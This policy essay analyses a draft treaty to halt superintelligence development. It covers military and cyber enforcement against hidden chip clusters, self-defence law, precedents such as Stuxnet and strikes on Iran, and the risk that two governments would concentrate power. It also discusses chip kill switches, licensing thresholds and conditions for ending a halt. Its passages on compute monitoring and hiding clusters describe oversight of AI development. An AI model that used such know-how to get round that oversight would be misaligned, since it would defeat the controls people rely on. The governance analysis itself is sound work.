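Sanctions may well fail. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear program. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* describes a case closer to AI. Within a year of tighter American controls on advanced chips, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips for a Huawei phone. But a coalition that included both the United States and China could apply much more pressure than the United States did alone, and few other countries have industry comparable to China's.

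If the pressure failed, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, disable the facility, or destroy the hardware in a military strike. The member would have to limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves much to the attacker's judgment. It could not use the action to gain territory or resources or to overthrow a government.

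The attacker would also publish a statement explaining its purpose and naming the activities and assets it was targeting. The statement would commit the attacker to stop once the coalition certified that the dangerous work had ended, someone verified that the chips had been surrendered or destroyed, or the attacker itself decided that the threat had passed.

The Executive Council would review every action afterward. If it found that an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it could demand extra monitoring of the attacker, take away some of its AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against it. But a single member could attack without anyone's prior approval if it judged its own evidence good enough. The other members would promise not to treat a measured action as a provocation and not to retaliate. Read literally, that promise covers strikes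 on a member's own territory.

Countries that never joined are targets too, and they have fewer protections. A member accused by another member has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A non-member has no such right to a hearing, and it has made no promise not to retaliate.

### A suspected cluster outside the agreement

Suppose satellite images show new power lines and cooling equipment at a guarded site in a country that refused to join. A former technician says the building holds 10,000 smuggled H100s. The government says it uses the computers to forecast the weather.

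The Executive Council could ask for more information, but the country would have no duty to admit inspectors. The technician's story might be credible evidence that the chips exist, but not of what they are used for. The draft doesn't define "credible", so members could easily disagree about whether the story was enough. Some would argue that the cluster itself was a violation, since the draft denies non-members any chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised.

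The next decision would be whether there was time for sanctions. That depends on the size of the cluster and on how much training makes a model dangerous. If each chip runs at half its capacity, that training would take roughly the following times.

| H100 chips | Time to reach the draft's limit (10²⁴ FLOP) | Time to reach a hundred times the limit (10²⁶ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 days | 6 years |
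| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |

A project with 10,000 chips could exceed the limit before diplomats had met, but it would need most of a year for a training run a hundred times the limit. Nobody knows which of these runs would be dangerous, so one member might allow months for sanctions to work while another declared an emergency.

Suppose the countries enforcing the halt try sanctions, the target country holds out, and a permanent member of the Security Council vetoes a resolution against it. One of the enforcing countries decides to act. It might first sabotage the data center's cooling system or intercept a shipment of replacement parts. If it bombed the site, it would announce that the attacks would end once the chips were gone. Satellites could show a collapsed roof, but someone would probably have to enter the building to confirm that the chips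 no longer worked. A government that has just been bombed has little reason to let foreign inspectors in, and without them the attacker would have to decide for itself when to stop.

If the computers really had been forecasting the weather, the Council could punish the attacker, but Article XII does not provide compensation for the attacked country.

Yudkowsky discusses a harder version, in which North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear weapons, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He would have diplomats explain that the United States and China are terrified and will destroy the site with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because doing so would end badly for North Korea, but he would accept the risk.

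His position makes sense if the data center is dangerous enough. Suppose a strike has a 5 percent chance of provoking a nuclear attack that kills ten million people, or 500,000 expected deaths. With eight billion people alive, the strike saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about one in 16,000:

500,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000625

These numbers are invented, but they show a problem with the reasoning. Nobody can estimate the danger of a single cluster to within one part in 16,000. A government that decided this way could justify bombing a building on very weak evidence, and the requirement of credible evidence would restrain it only if it applied that requirement strictly.

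### When the suspect is the United States or China

Article XII makes no exception for the countries that would run the agreement. But the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory in the Executive Council, and presumably also a finding that it had broken the rules.

Suppose Chinese intelligence concludes that the United States is hiding a cluster. China would receive all the information the agreement's technical staff collect, and it could publish what it knew. If the United States still vetoed an inspection, China could impose sanctions, restart its own AI development, or act alone under Article XII. An airstrike on American soil would risk nuclear war, even if both governments had promised not to retaliate. Cyber sabotage seems much more likely. The two countries would then be close to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each holds back because the other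 might sabotage its projects.

Scher and colleagues recognize part of this problem when they write that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government in that position might resume the race rather than attack a nuclear power. For the two strongest members, then, the main deterrent to cheating is probably that it would end the halt.

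*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same article on Protective Actions but a different council. The council would have 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and could order an inspection by majority vote. If every member voted, a majority would be eight, so neither the United States nor China could block an inspection alone.

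Either country could still keep the inspectors out, but doing so would openly break the treaty, and other governments would learn something from the refusal. But a great power might never join on these terms. Scher and colleagues expect powerful countries to sign only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests, and a global halt would be impossible without the United States and China.

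### The self-defense argument

Article XII bases the right to attack on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves a country's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, and that the threat could develop so quickly that countries may have to defend themselves before an armed attack occurs.

Some lawyers read Article 51 literally, as permitting self-defense only after an attack has begun. Many others think it also permits self-defense when an attack is imminent. Their usual standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, argued that the need for self-defense had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."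 Few lawyers accept preventive force against a danger that might develop later.

A secret training run fits this standard badly. If there is time for months of sanctions, there is time for deliberation. The run also might never produce superintelligence. And a government that builds a misaligned AI by mistake isn't attacking anyone, even if the result would be worse than any attack.

The best legal reply is that imminence should depend on the last chance to act. The American and British governments have both argued that one relevant factor is whether there is likely to be a later chance to prevent an attack. If a superintelligence could kill everyone soon after its creation, the last chance might come while it was still in training. This reply deals with the timing, but a court would still have to treat an accident as an armed attack and accept the pessimists' view of the danger, or something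 close to it.

Members could perhaps avoid the problem among themselves by consenting to enforcement in advance. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state to stop genocide. But a treaty can't take away the rights of a country that never signed it, so members' agreement that a strike is not aggression would not make it lawful to strike a country outside the treaty. The Security Council could authorize such a strike, because the Charter lets it respond to threats to peace without waiting for an attack. Any of its five permanent members could veto the authorization.

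Yudkowsky concedes that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to threaten to bomb countries outside it. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The attack is a political precedent, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it as a violation of the UN Charter. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thinks Israel was right to attack, but points out that nobody signed an agreement authorizing such attacks to stop nuclear proliferation. The commenter expects that such an agreement would be very incendiary.

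### What earlier attacks achieved

Scher and colleagues cite several past operations against weapons programs, but they caution that precedents show only that a measure is possible, not that it will work. The results of these operations are mixed at best.

Stuxnet, malicious software reportedly made by the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, according to outside estimates. It did not start a war, which is an advantage of sabotage. But Iran replaced the centrifuges and had about 19,000 by the time it accepted limits on its program in 2015. Stuxnet probably did little to deter Iran, since the attackers depended on secrecy and never announced what Iran would have to do to avoid another attack. Article XII would require such an announcement, though a member could delay it for security reasons.

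Operation Desert Fox was a four-day American and British bombing campaign against Iraq in December 1998, after Iraq had obstructed UN weapons inspectors. American commanders thought it set back Iraq's missile program by a year or two. The inspectors left shortly before the bombing and could not return for almost four years. During that time foreign governments knew much less about Iraq's weapons, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to remove stockpiles that turned out not to exist. This is probably the most worrying of the precedents for a halt, because bombing meant to enforce inspections ended them, and the lack of good information then helped bring about a much larger war.

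In June 2025, Israel attacked many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and nine days later the United States bombed sites that included Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. American estimates of the delay to Iran's program ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran then suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The kind of force Yudkowsky describes depends on countries believing that they can avoid it by complying, but Iran was negotiating with the United States when Israel attacked, so other governments may doubt that talks would protect them.

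By March 2026 the United States and Iran were at war. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, and that debris from a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. According to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers. The strikes interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* adds that American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data center in Tehran the same month, and that Iran later threatened many American technology companies.

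These attacks make one part of Article XII look more practical, because they show that a country can disable a large data center with drones. They also show how many civilians may depend on such a center. Under the draft, members would have to keep AI chips apart from ordinary computers where possible, which would reduce the harm from a strike. But a country outside the agreement would have no reason to follow that rule, and might even put the chips next to a hospital's servers to discourage an attack.

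The damage from a strike on AI hardware could be harder to repair than the damage from the strikes on Iran. Iran could build its own centrifuges, while most countries would have to replace destroyed chips from a supply chain that the coalition controlled. A raid that destroyed 10,000 H100s might therefore stop a project for years. It would not destroy copies of the model or the researchers' knowledge, and a government that expected a raid could bury its next cluster inside a mountain.

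### From a missing shipment to a war

Critics of enforcement worry most about what happens when monitoring fails. Suppose 10,000 chips disappear on their way to an American data center. Thieves may have stolen them, but China can't be sure that the United States didn't take them. According to the table above, whoever has the chips could exceed the training limit in 2.3 days, while the dispute procedure gives the United States five days to explain the loss. Scher and colleagues copied this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention and halved its ten-day deadline because AI develops quickly. They think even five days may be too long. But a shorter deadline would leave less time to discover that the alarm was false.

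The danger is worse because the draft lets countries keep their existing chips. If a government left the agreement and began training, others might have only weeks to respond. Scher and colleagues accept that this is a serious concern, and write that if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would still leave the chips in place so that people can keep using AI, and they hope that good verification and a clear willingness to enforce the rules will be enough. Someone who fears war more than the loss of today's AI services might reasonably choose dismantling.

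Muhammad Amir, in his article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that nuclear arms control is a good template for setting rules about AI but a bad one for enforcing them, since inspectors can't examine an AI model as they would a reactor. He thinks verification would therefore be too weak to sustain a pause, which would fail as soon as one side suspected the other of cheating. Amir underestimates how much inspectors can learn by tracking chips, but his objection is much stronger for small secret projects and for research, which chip monitoring may miss.

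Supporters reply that war is more likely when threats are vague. Yudkowsky mentions a view among historians that Hitler misread Britain's polite diplomatic warnings before invading Poland in 1939, and he thinks Saddam Hussein made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990. Supporters therefore argue that governments that would bomb a secret superintelligence project should say so early and plainly, so that nobody starts one by miscalculation. Scher and colleagues add that written rules can limit the use of force. Without Article XII, a frightened government could still attack a data center, but it would not have agreed to state its aims, stop when it achieved them, or submit to a review.

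This is a good argument for being explicit about what is forbidden. A government that knows a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP could bring an attack can easily stay below that limit. But Article XII is much less explicit about what counts as credible evidence or an emergency, and a country can't reliably avoid an attack that depends on what a rival's intelligence service believes. A public threat can also make it harder for a government to wait for stronger evidence. If it has promised to bomb secret data centers and then hesitates, other countries may conclude that it was bluffing.

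Members could reduce the danger by amending the draft to require independent technical experts to examine the evidence before any attack, except in a true emergency. They could also give non-members the same chance to explain themselves that members have. Both changes would delay action, which worries pessimists because a dangerous model might already be in training. Someone who mainly fears war would probably insist on the delay.

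## Whether enforcement would concentrate power dangerously

Governments that can inspect every large data center and attack the ones they suspect could use the same powers to dominate other countries or their own citizens. Nora Belrose raised this objection in the 2023 debate on pausing AI. She doubted that governments would ever agree on an effective global pause, and she thought one would do more harm than good because the institutions enforcing it would raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny", which she considers itself an existential catastrophe. Better enforcement would strengthen this second objection, so supporters of a halt can't answer it by improving enforcement.

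An expert who advised the US government on export controls for AI chips argues that strict controls would give whoever ran them great power over ordinary life, and might do so while democracy is already weakening. Governments can control uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity because it has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, but AI chips have countless legitimate uses. The adviser spent months looking for a way to block only the most dangerous uses while preserving everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably isn't one. The adviser supports some export controls but thinks severe ones could cause a disaster of their own.

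Nick Bostrom wrote in 2019 that some future invention might be so destructive that only intensive surveillance and a global authority could contain it. But he also wrote that surveillance could help a despot stay in power, and that if a harmful ideology took over a world government, no other country would remain to show people a better way. He did not try to settle which danger is greater, but he warned that a surveillance system may make oppression more likely even while governments only keep it in reserve. That warning applies to the off switch, which Barnett and Scher want governments to build before anyone agrees to a halt.

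The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that controls of this kind, which keep powerful AI away from most people, would require "increasingly draconian measures". Their reasons are that training keeps getting cheaper and the necessary knowledge is already widespread. Narayanan adds, in slides published by the World Bank, that many proposed defenses against superintelligence would concentrate power in companies as well as governments. Both would rather make society resilient, so that it can absorb an attack or an accident, and divide oversight among several regulators. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that policymakers who neglect resilience now may later have to take more extreme and less effective measures.

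Narayanan and Kapoor mainly criticize rules that let a few approved companies build powerful AI and keep it from everyone else. That part of their criticism doesn't apply to a halt, which would stop those companies too. But their worry about harsher controls applies in full. Scher and colleagues would avoid ever-tighter limits on chips by banning the research that makes training cheaper, and that ban is one of the powers critics fear.

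### Two governments and their staff

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council sets policy, decides the budget and approves inspections. If the treaty had begun in late 2026, with the United States and China as the only Council members, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would have led the two governments in charge. The Council oversees the Coalition Technical Body, whose staff coordinate the monitoring. It appoints the body's director-general for a four-year term and can recall them. The director-general can change a training limit at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

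The Council can act only when its members agree, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. This protects the United States and China from each other, since China would be very unlikely to approve a rule that helped the United States dominate it. But it does not protect anyone else if the two governments agree to use their power against them.

The two could also rewrite the treaty, because an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it. Other members can suggest changes, which the Council may ignore, and can attend a review conference every three years. The support of two parties is enough to amend the treaty under Scher and colleagues' text, although their commentary says major revisions would need "substantial support from the parties". A country that disliked an amendment could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large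 chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or let inspectors permanently disable them.

Suppose that after some years the United States and China decide a joint superintelligence project would be safe enough. They could amend the treaty to permit their own project and keep the limits on everyone else. They might not need an amendment for large training runs, because the technical body can exempt runs above the upper limit if the director-general considers them safe, and the Council chooses the director-general. The ban on building superintelligence would still apply, but the same two governments would interpret it.

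A less dramatic abuse is probably more likely, in which an inspector blocks a foreign company to protect a competitor at home. A Brazilian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model, for example, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector, and either could refuse. Brazil could complain, but its complaint would go to the Council.

Scher and colleagues have practical reasons for this design. AI changes quickly, and two governments can revise a rule faster than 150. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries outvote it on a matter of survival. The Council can also grow, and the draft leaves its final membership to negotiation. These are good reasons to expect a small council, but they don't reduce the danger it would pose to the countries outside it.

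### What the two governments would learn

The technical body must pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. That includes the registers of every large chip cluster in the member countries, inspection results, and reports on training runs, including all their code. Other members do not have the same right to this information.

American or Chinese officials could pass trade secrets to their own companies, learn which foreign researchers were worth recruiting or threatening, and, in a war, use the registers to locate an enemy's computers. The rule exists because neither government would trust an intermediary that might hide the other's cheating. A filter that protected Brazil's secrets could therefore make the agreement less credible to the two countries it most depends on.

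Other parts of the draft require the technical body to guard commercial and state secrets, protect whistleblowers' identities, and keep members from getting models that others trained. Scher and colleagues don't explain which rule takes precedence when these conflict with the duty to share information with members. The conflict is worst for whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer in Shenzhen reports a secret Chinese cluster. The staff may reveal the engineer's identity only when strictly necessary, but they must also give China all the information they receive, and a detailed account of one building could identify its source even without a name. An American engineer would have the same problem with the American government. Drafters could fix this fairly easily by requiring the staff to withhold such reports from the accused government.

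### Power over other countries' chips

The draft would deny AI chips to outsiders. Members would also need the technical body's permission to sell outsiders many ordinary chips, including any made with 28-nanometer or more advanced methods, which produce the processors in phones and many other everyday devices. If these restrictions didn't stop a country, Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also ban its people from renting AI chips or using AI models over the internet.

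The chip embargo is meant to give countries a reason to join, and it would probably work. But the Council could also demand something unrelated in return for chips, such as a military base or support in a trade dispute. Article XII forbids members from using attacks on AI projects as a pretext for taking territory or resources, but the draft has no similar rule for chip embargoes.

Members would depend on the Council too. It would have to approve every sale of machines for making AI chips, even between two members, and would consider the risk of the buyer later withdrawing. A government that often quarreled with Washington or Beijing could look likely to withdraw. The Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Once engineers have developed reliable remote switches, it could disable chips whose use inspectors can't verify.

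Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues hope Taiwan would follow the agreement without signing it, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections through a separate arrangement that involves the United States. If it accepted the chip rules on similar terms, the Chinese government would presumably receive the monitoring data on Taiwan's chip factories and could veto their purchases of new equipment.

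### Abuse at home

Each member would need a domestic agency that knows the researchers in fields close to restricted AI research and punishes anyone who breaks the ban. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may have to be severe, and suggest that countries could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The research covered by the restrictions would change as technology did, which would give officials room for abuse. A government that didn't want a university to test the software its police use for surveillance could claim that the tests might teach people how to build better AI. Interviews of researchers by foreign officials might not expose such abuse, because a researcher's own government may sit in to prevent misconduct by the foreigners. A researcher with a complaint against that government would then have to make it in front of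 its officials.

Some of the American precedents that Scher and colleagues cite are not very reassuring. The United States treated encryption as a military item until 1996, which held back its civilian use, and over the decades the government has imposed hundreds of secrecy orders on patents related to cryptography. In 1979 it tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the secrecy law behind it violates freedom of speech. The encryption rules were far too broad, but the government eventually relaxed them under pressure from companies and researchers who were free to complain. Critics in an authoritarian country would be less likely to succeed, and the draft does not require members to let researchers appeal to a court.

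Moving chips into monitored facilities would give governments another way to abuse their power. A newspaper that owned a cluster of 30 chips would probably have to send them to a shared data center and use them remotely, and a government could then cut off its access during an election. Cloud customers already face this risk. Because military and intelligence data centers would be inspected less strictly, a security service might keep most of the AI it uses for surveillance while the government supervised almost everyone else's AI.

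Enforcement seems more likely to give two governments a lasting privilege, and to bring more repression at home, than to create a world dictatorship. A world dictatorship would require one of two nuclear rivals to subdue the other, or both to keep cooperating against everyone else.

### One to ten people

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk". They mainly reply that AI companies are creating a larger risk of the same kind. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, with little public oversight and few ways for anyone to remove them. A halt would give governments time to create institutions that could prevent this.

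They also point out that governments already do much of what a halt requires. The United States conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, controls exports, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Where a halt would need new powers, they propose limiting the danger by sharing control among countries, defining each power narrowly and being open about its use.

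The draft follows these principles unevenly. Many of its powers are fairly narrow, and the technical body takes over only the functions that Scher and colleagues think countries can't perform separately. Control is shared, but at first between only two governments. The draft is weakest on openness. A member that attacks a data center must publish its reasons, but the technical body isn't required to publish regular reports on its work.

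The argument about one to ten people is stronger than these safeguards, but it depends on three conditions. The superintelligence has to obey those people. They have to be well ahead of their competitors, because otherwise several companies might limit one another's power. And their government must not take over the project. If it did, political leaders would have the power instead, which might be no better.

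The risk of permanent dictatorship also supports the reply. Ordinary dictators grow old, quarrel with their allies and sometimes lose wars. A superintelligence could protect a ruler against all of these, but nobody would have one under a working halt. The governments enforcing the halt would still have surveillance software, police and control of the chips, which is enough to run a terrible government but perhaps not to make it last forever.

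Critics reasonably reply that the states enforcing the halt would know more than anyone about where the chips were and who could build advanced AI. If those states later decided to build superintelligence themselves, hardly anyone could compete with them. The halt might then only have changed who the one to ten people were, from company executives to the leaders of two countries.

### The record of nuclear and chemical inspectors

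Arms control provides the best evidence that intrusive inspection needn't lead to tyranny. Scher and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras, 400 other sensors and 23,000 seals. The inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention has verified the destruction of most of the 97 declared production sites. The IAEA has done this work for more than half a century and the chemical inspectorate since 1997, and neither has come close to governing anyone.

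But the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate are much weaker than the bodies in the draft. The IAEA's board has 35 member countries, and the inspectorate's council has 41. No two governments can rewrite either treaty on their own. If a country requests a challenge inspection for chemical weapons, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it, so the accused country can't block it alone. Neither body can shut down a country's electricity or its chemical industry.

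The weakness of existing inspectorates is also why they have sometimes failed. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving it. Scher and colleagues think a halt can't tolerate even one such failure, so they ask for stronger powers. The good behavior of weak inspectorates is little evidence of how people would use those powers.

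Even these limited powers attracted abuse. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove the head of the chemical inspectorate, José Bustani, who was then trying to bring Iraq into the convention. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. The United States had to win a vote of the member countries to remove him, whereas under the draft the American and Chinese governments could recall the director-general by themselves.

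A separate UN commission inspected Iraq's weapons in the 1990s, and American intelligence used its work as cover for eavesdropping on the Iraqi government. After the press revealed the spying in 1999, Iraq's old complaint that the inspectors were spies looked partly true. Under the draft, the two leading governments would have the right to receive all the inspectors' information, so other countries would have good reason to expect spying from the start.

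The draft compares favorably with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the other members. The draft's limits on training would bind the United States and China along with everyone else. As long as the two countries didn't exempt themselves, they would have privileges in running the halt but no superintelligence of their own.

### Two gradings of the same danger

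MIRI's researchers haven't been consistent about how the halt compares with the present course. In May 2025, Barnett and Scher rated the risk of lock-in as Mid under both the halt and the Light-Touch scenario, which is roughly the present arrangement. In November, they and their co-authors wrote that the default course carries "far greater authoritarianism risk" than the halt agreement.

The two judgments can both be true. The tied grades may hide a large difference, and Light-Touch may be only the first stage of what happens by default. Barnett and Scher don't expect Light-Touch to last, because governments will want control of AI once it becomes important enough to their security. If the American government then started a national project, the grade for lock-in would rise to High. The November text does mention that a company might build superintelligence in partnership with government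 agencies.

Still, neither text gives an estimate or explains the stronger wording. Barnett and Scher claim that an off switch built and enforced by many countries, with the same duties for all of them, is the least authoritarian way to reach a halt. This only compares kinds of halt, so it doesn't show that a halt is less dangerous than no halt. A council of two is also quite different from the arrangement they describe.

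### When the added risk is worth it

A simple calculation shows why this comparison matters so much. Let m be the chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe without a halt, and h the chance that a halt prevents it. Let a be the chance of permanent tyranny without a halt, and t the chance with one. Suppose that both outcomes are equally bad and that at most one of them happens. The total chance of disaster is then m + a without a halt and (1 − h) × m + t with one, so the halt is better when:

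h × m > t − a

The left side is the misalignment risk the halt removes, and the right side is the tyranny risk it adds. Suppose the halt has an even chance of working, so h is 0.5. For a pessimist who sets m at 0.9, the left side is 0.45, so the halt could add up to 45 percentage points to the risk of tyranny and still be worth it. For an optimist who sets m at 0.02, the left side is 0.01, so the halt could add only one percentage point.

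Nobody can estimate the risk of world tyranny to within one percentage point, so the optimist's decision depends almost entirely on whether t is larger or smaller than a. If t is clearly larger, the halt is a mistake. If t is smaller, the right side is negative, and the halt is better even for someone who thinks misalignment is impossible. Barnett and Scher's equal grades are too coarse to show that t and a are exactly equal. If they were, any chance of preventing a misalignment catastrophe would be enough to favor the halt.

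People can use a superintelligence to rule the world only if it obeys them. Ignoring tyrannies that rely on weaker AI, a is therefore the chance that alignment works, 1 − m, multiplied by the chance that somebody then seizes permanent power. If that second chance is 30 percent, a is about 29 percent for the optimist but only 3 percent for the pessimist, who expects the people in charge to die along with everyone else. So the argument about one to ten people is strongest for those who think misalignment is unlikely, and who therefore reject the main reason for a halt.

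The other number, t, has two parts. The enforcement powers might themselves produce a tyranny, with a chance that we can call e. And if the halt fails, the old risk of tyranny comes back, which adds (1 − h) × a. Putting e + (1 − h) × a in place of t gives a simpler condition:

h × (m + a) > e

| View | m | Chance of tyranny if alignment works | a | Highest acceptable e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 90% | 30% | 3% | 46.5% |
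| Optimist who distrusts whoever would own superintelligence | 2% | 30% | 29.4% | 15.7% |
| Optimist who trusts them | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

These numbers are invented, and h is still one half. The two optimists agree about alignment but could easily disagree about a halt. Someone who thought enforcement had a 10 percent chance of ending in tyranny would favor the halt in the first two rows and oppose it in the third.

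The adviser on export controls thinks a tyranny could be worse than extinction, because it might involve vast suffering. If tyranny is twice as bad as extinction, the pessimist's limit for e falls from 46.5 to 24 percent. The limit for the optimist who distrusts AI's future owners barely changes, from 15.7 to 15.2 percent, because that person is mostly comparing one tyranny with another. So whether dread of tyranny is a reason to oppose a halt depends on where one expects the tyranny to come from.

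The calculation also assumes that a successful halt permanently removes the risk of tyranny by superintelligence. If someone builds superintelligence after the halt ends, part of that risk returns, and the highest acceptable e is lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this calculation. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. The same is true of every estimate of the probability of tyranny, so the formula can show which disagreement matters but can't settle it.

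Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that do some good, or at least no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right. They also hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A halt clearly fails this test. But a company that builds superintelligence also exposes everyone to a risk on the basis of a controversial belief that it can control the result. The principle applies only to governments, so it doesn't forbid the company from taking that risk, but people who might die as a result may not find that reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that if future AI is superintelligent, limiting who can build it looks appealing and may even be necessary, but they don't think that is the right way to see future AI.

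### Spreading the power

The most obvious improvement would be a larger council, such as the 15-member one in the treaty draft that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Governments could also separate the Council's jobs, so that the countries writing the rules don't also choose the chief inspector and judge the complaints. Both changes would slow decisions, which would be an advantage when the decision is whether to loosen the limits.

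Control could also be built into the chips. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches, with which the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's large chip clusters. They suggest this mainly to discourage either country from leaving the agreement. The switches would also make it harder for either country to use the halt to its own advantage, but they would not protect other countries. They could also make a crisis worse, because each government might worry that the other was about to use its switch. A hacker who got into the system could destroy AI services that hospitals and banks relied on. A switch that turned chips off for a month would be safer than a permanent one.

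Another of their suggestions is a license that several countries must keep renewing. Every new AI chip would have a lock that stopped it from working unless enough governments approved. If n governments hold keys and q approvals are necessary, then q governments acting together can keep any chip running, and n − q + 1 acting together can shut it off. With 15 keyholders, the choices look like this:

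| Approvals needed | Governments that could shut off a country's chips | Governments that could keep a forbidden project running |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 15 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 |

If all 15 keyholder governments must approve a license, a forbidden project needs help from every one of them, but any single government can blackmail the rest by withholding its approval. If eight approvals are enough, blackmail requires eight governments to act together, but eight can also license a forbidden project. A threshold between these looks best. If 12 approvals were required, for example, four governments could block a license, but allies would probably vote together, so those four might in practice be one superpower and its friends. The keyholders could further reduce the danger of blackmail by agreeing to renew everyone's licenses or nobody's, except after a proven violation.

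Better inspection methods could reduce how much the inspectors learn. Their first task under the draft is to distinguish training new models from using old ones. This is easier than separating dangerous from harmless uses of chips, which the adviser found no way to do. For the first task, inspectors can learn a good deal from power use, heat and network traffic without reading anyone's messages. Operators could also let them examine code and data on site and log every access, so that less of it went to foreign capitals. Under the present draft, though, anything the technical body received would still go to Washington and Beijing.

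A late halt is likely to be more oppressive than an early one. If existing models can already do AI research when the halt begins, inspectors will also have to monitor what people ask those models to do, and the adviser's objection will apply fully.

The United States and China would have to give up the most under nearly all of these designs, and neither has an obvious reason to. But they can't control the world's chips without help from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies dominate parts of the supply chain. Scher and colleagues expect that countries with this leverage might join the Council. Their governments could refuse to cooperate with the monitoring until they had a seat on the Council or a key.

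## When and how a halt would end

Countries that fear different things could sign the same ban on AI development, because it would require the same action from all of them. Agreeing to restart would be harder. A government that stopped because it feared misalignment would need different evidence to resume than one that stopped because it feared unemployment, so how countries rank the risks would matter again once someone proposed lifting the halt.

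### One ban, several tests

Suppose Britain signs because it fears misalignment, India because it fears mass unemployment, and Japan because it fears that China will use a superintelligence to dominate Asia.

| Country | Main fear | Evidence that might satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Misalignment | Alignment methods that keep working on stronger models, even when hostile testers try to break them |
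| India | Unemployment | A large trial of taxes and payments that support people whose jobs AI has taken |
| Japan | Chinese dominance | Inspections showing that China has no lead, or a joint project that no single government controls |

India's test has little to do with computer science, so it could be met while nobody knew how to align a superintelligence. Japan's test can even conflict with Britain's. Proof that a superintelligence will reliably obey its owner would reassure Britain, but it would also make a Chinese superintelligence more useful to China. The same proof might worry India too, because companies will replace workers sooner with AI they can trust.

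The voting rule then decides which country's judgment determines when the halt ends. Say India is satisfied after six years, Japan after ten and Britain after 20. If everyone must consent to lifting the halt, it lasts 20 years. If a majority is enough, it lasts ten. If it lapses every two years unless everyone renews it, India can end it in year six, 14 years before Britain thinks it is safe to do so. An alignment pessimist should therefore care about the voting rule as much as about the inspections.

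### The conditions in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest four possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, and say the details are open to debate:

- Alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
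- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous AI.
- Governments have created a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution.

World leaders might add conditions for ending the halt that address unemployment, concentrated power or instability between states, which could cover the fears of India and Japan. But these conditions appear in the explanation of the agreement, not in its article on duration, which sets no time limit. Only the Executive Council could change that, so Britain, India and Japan would have no vote on when the halt ends.

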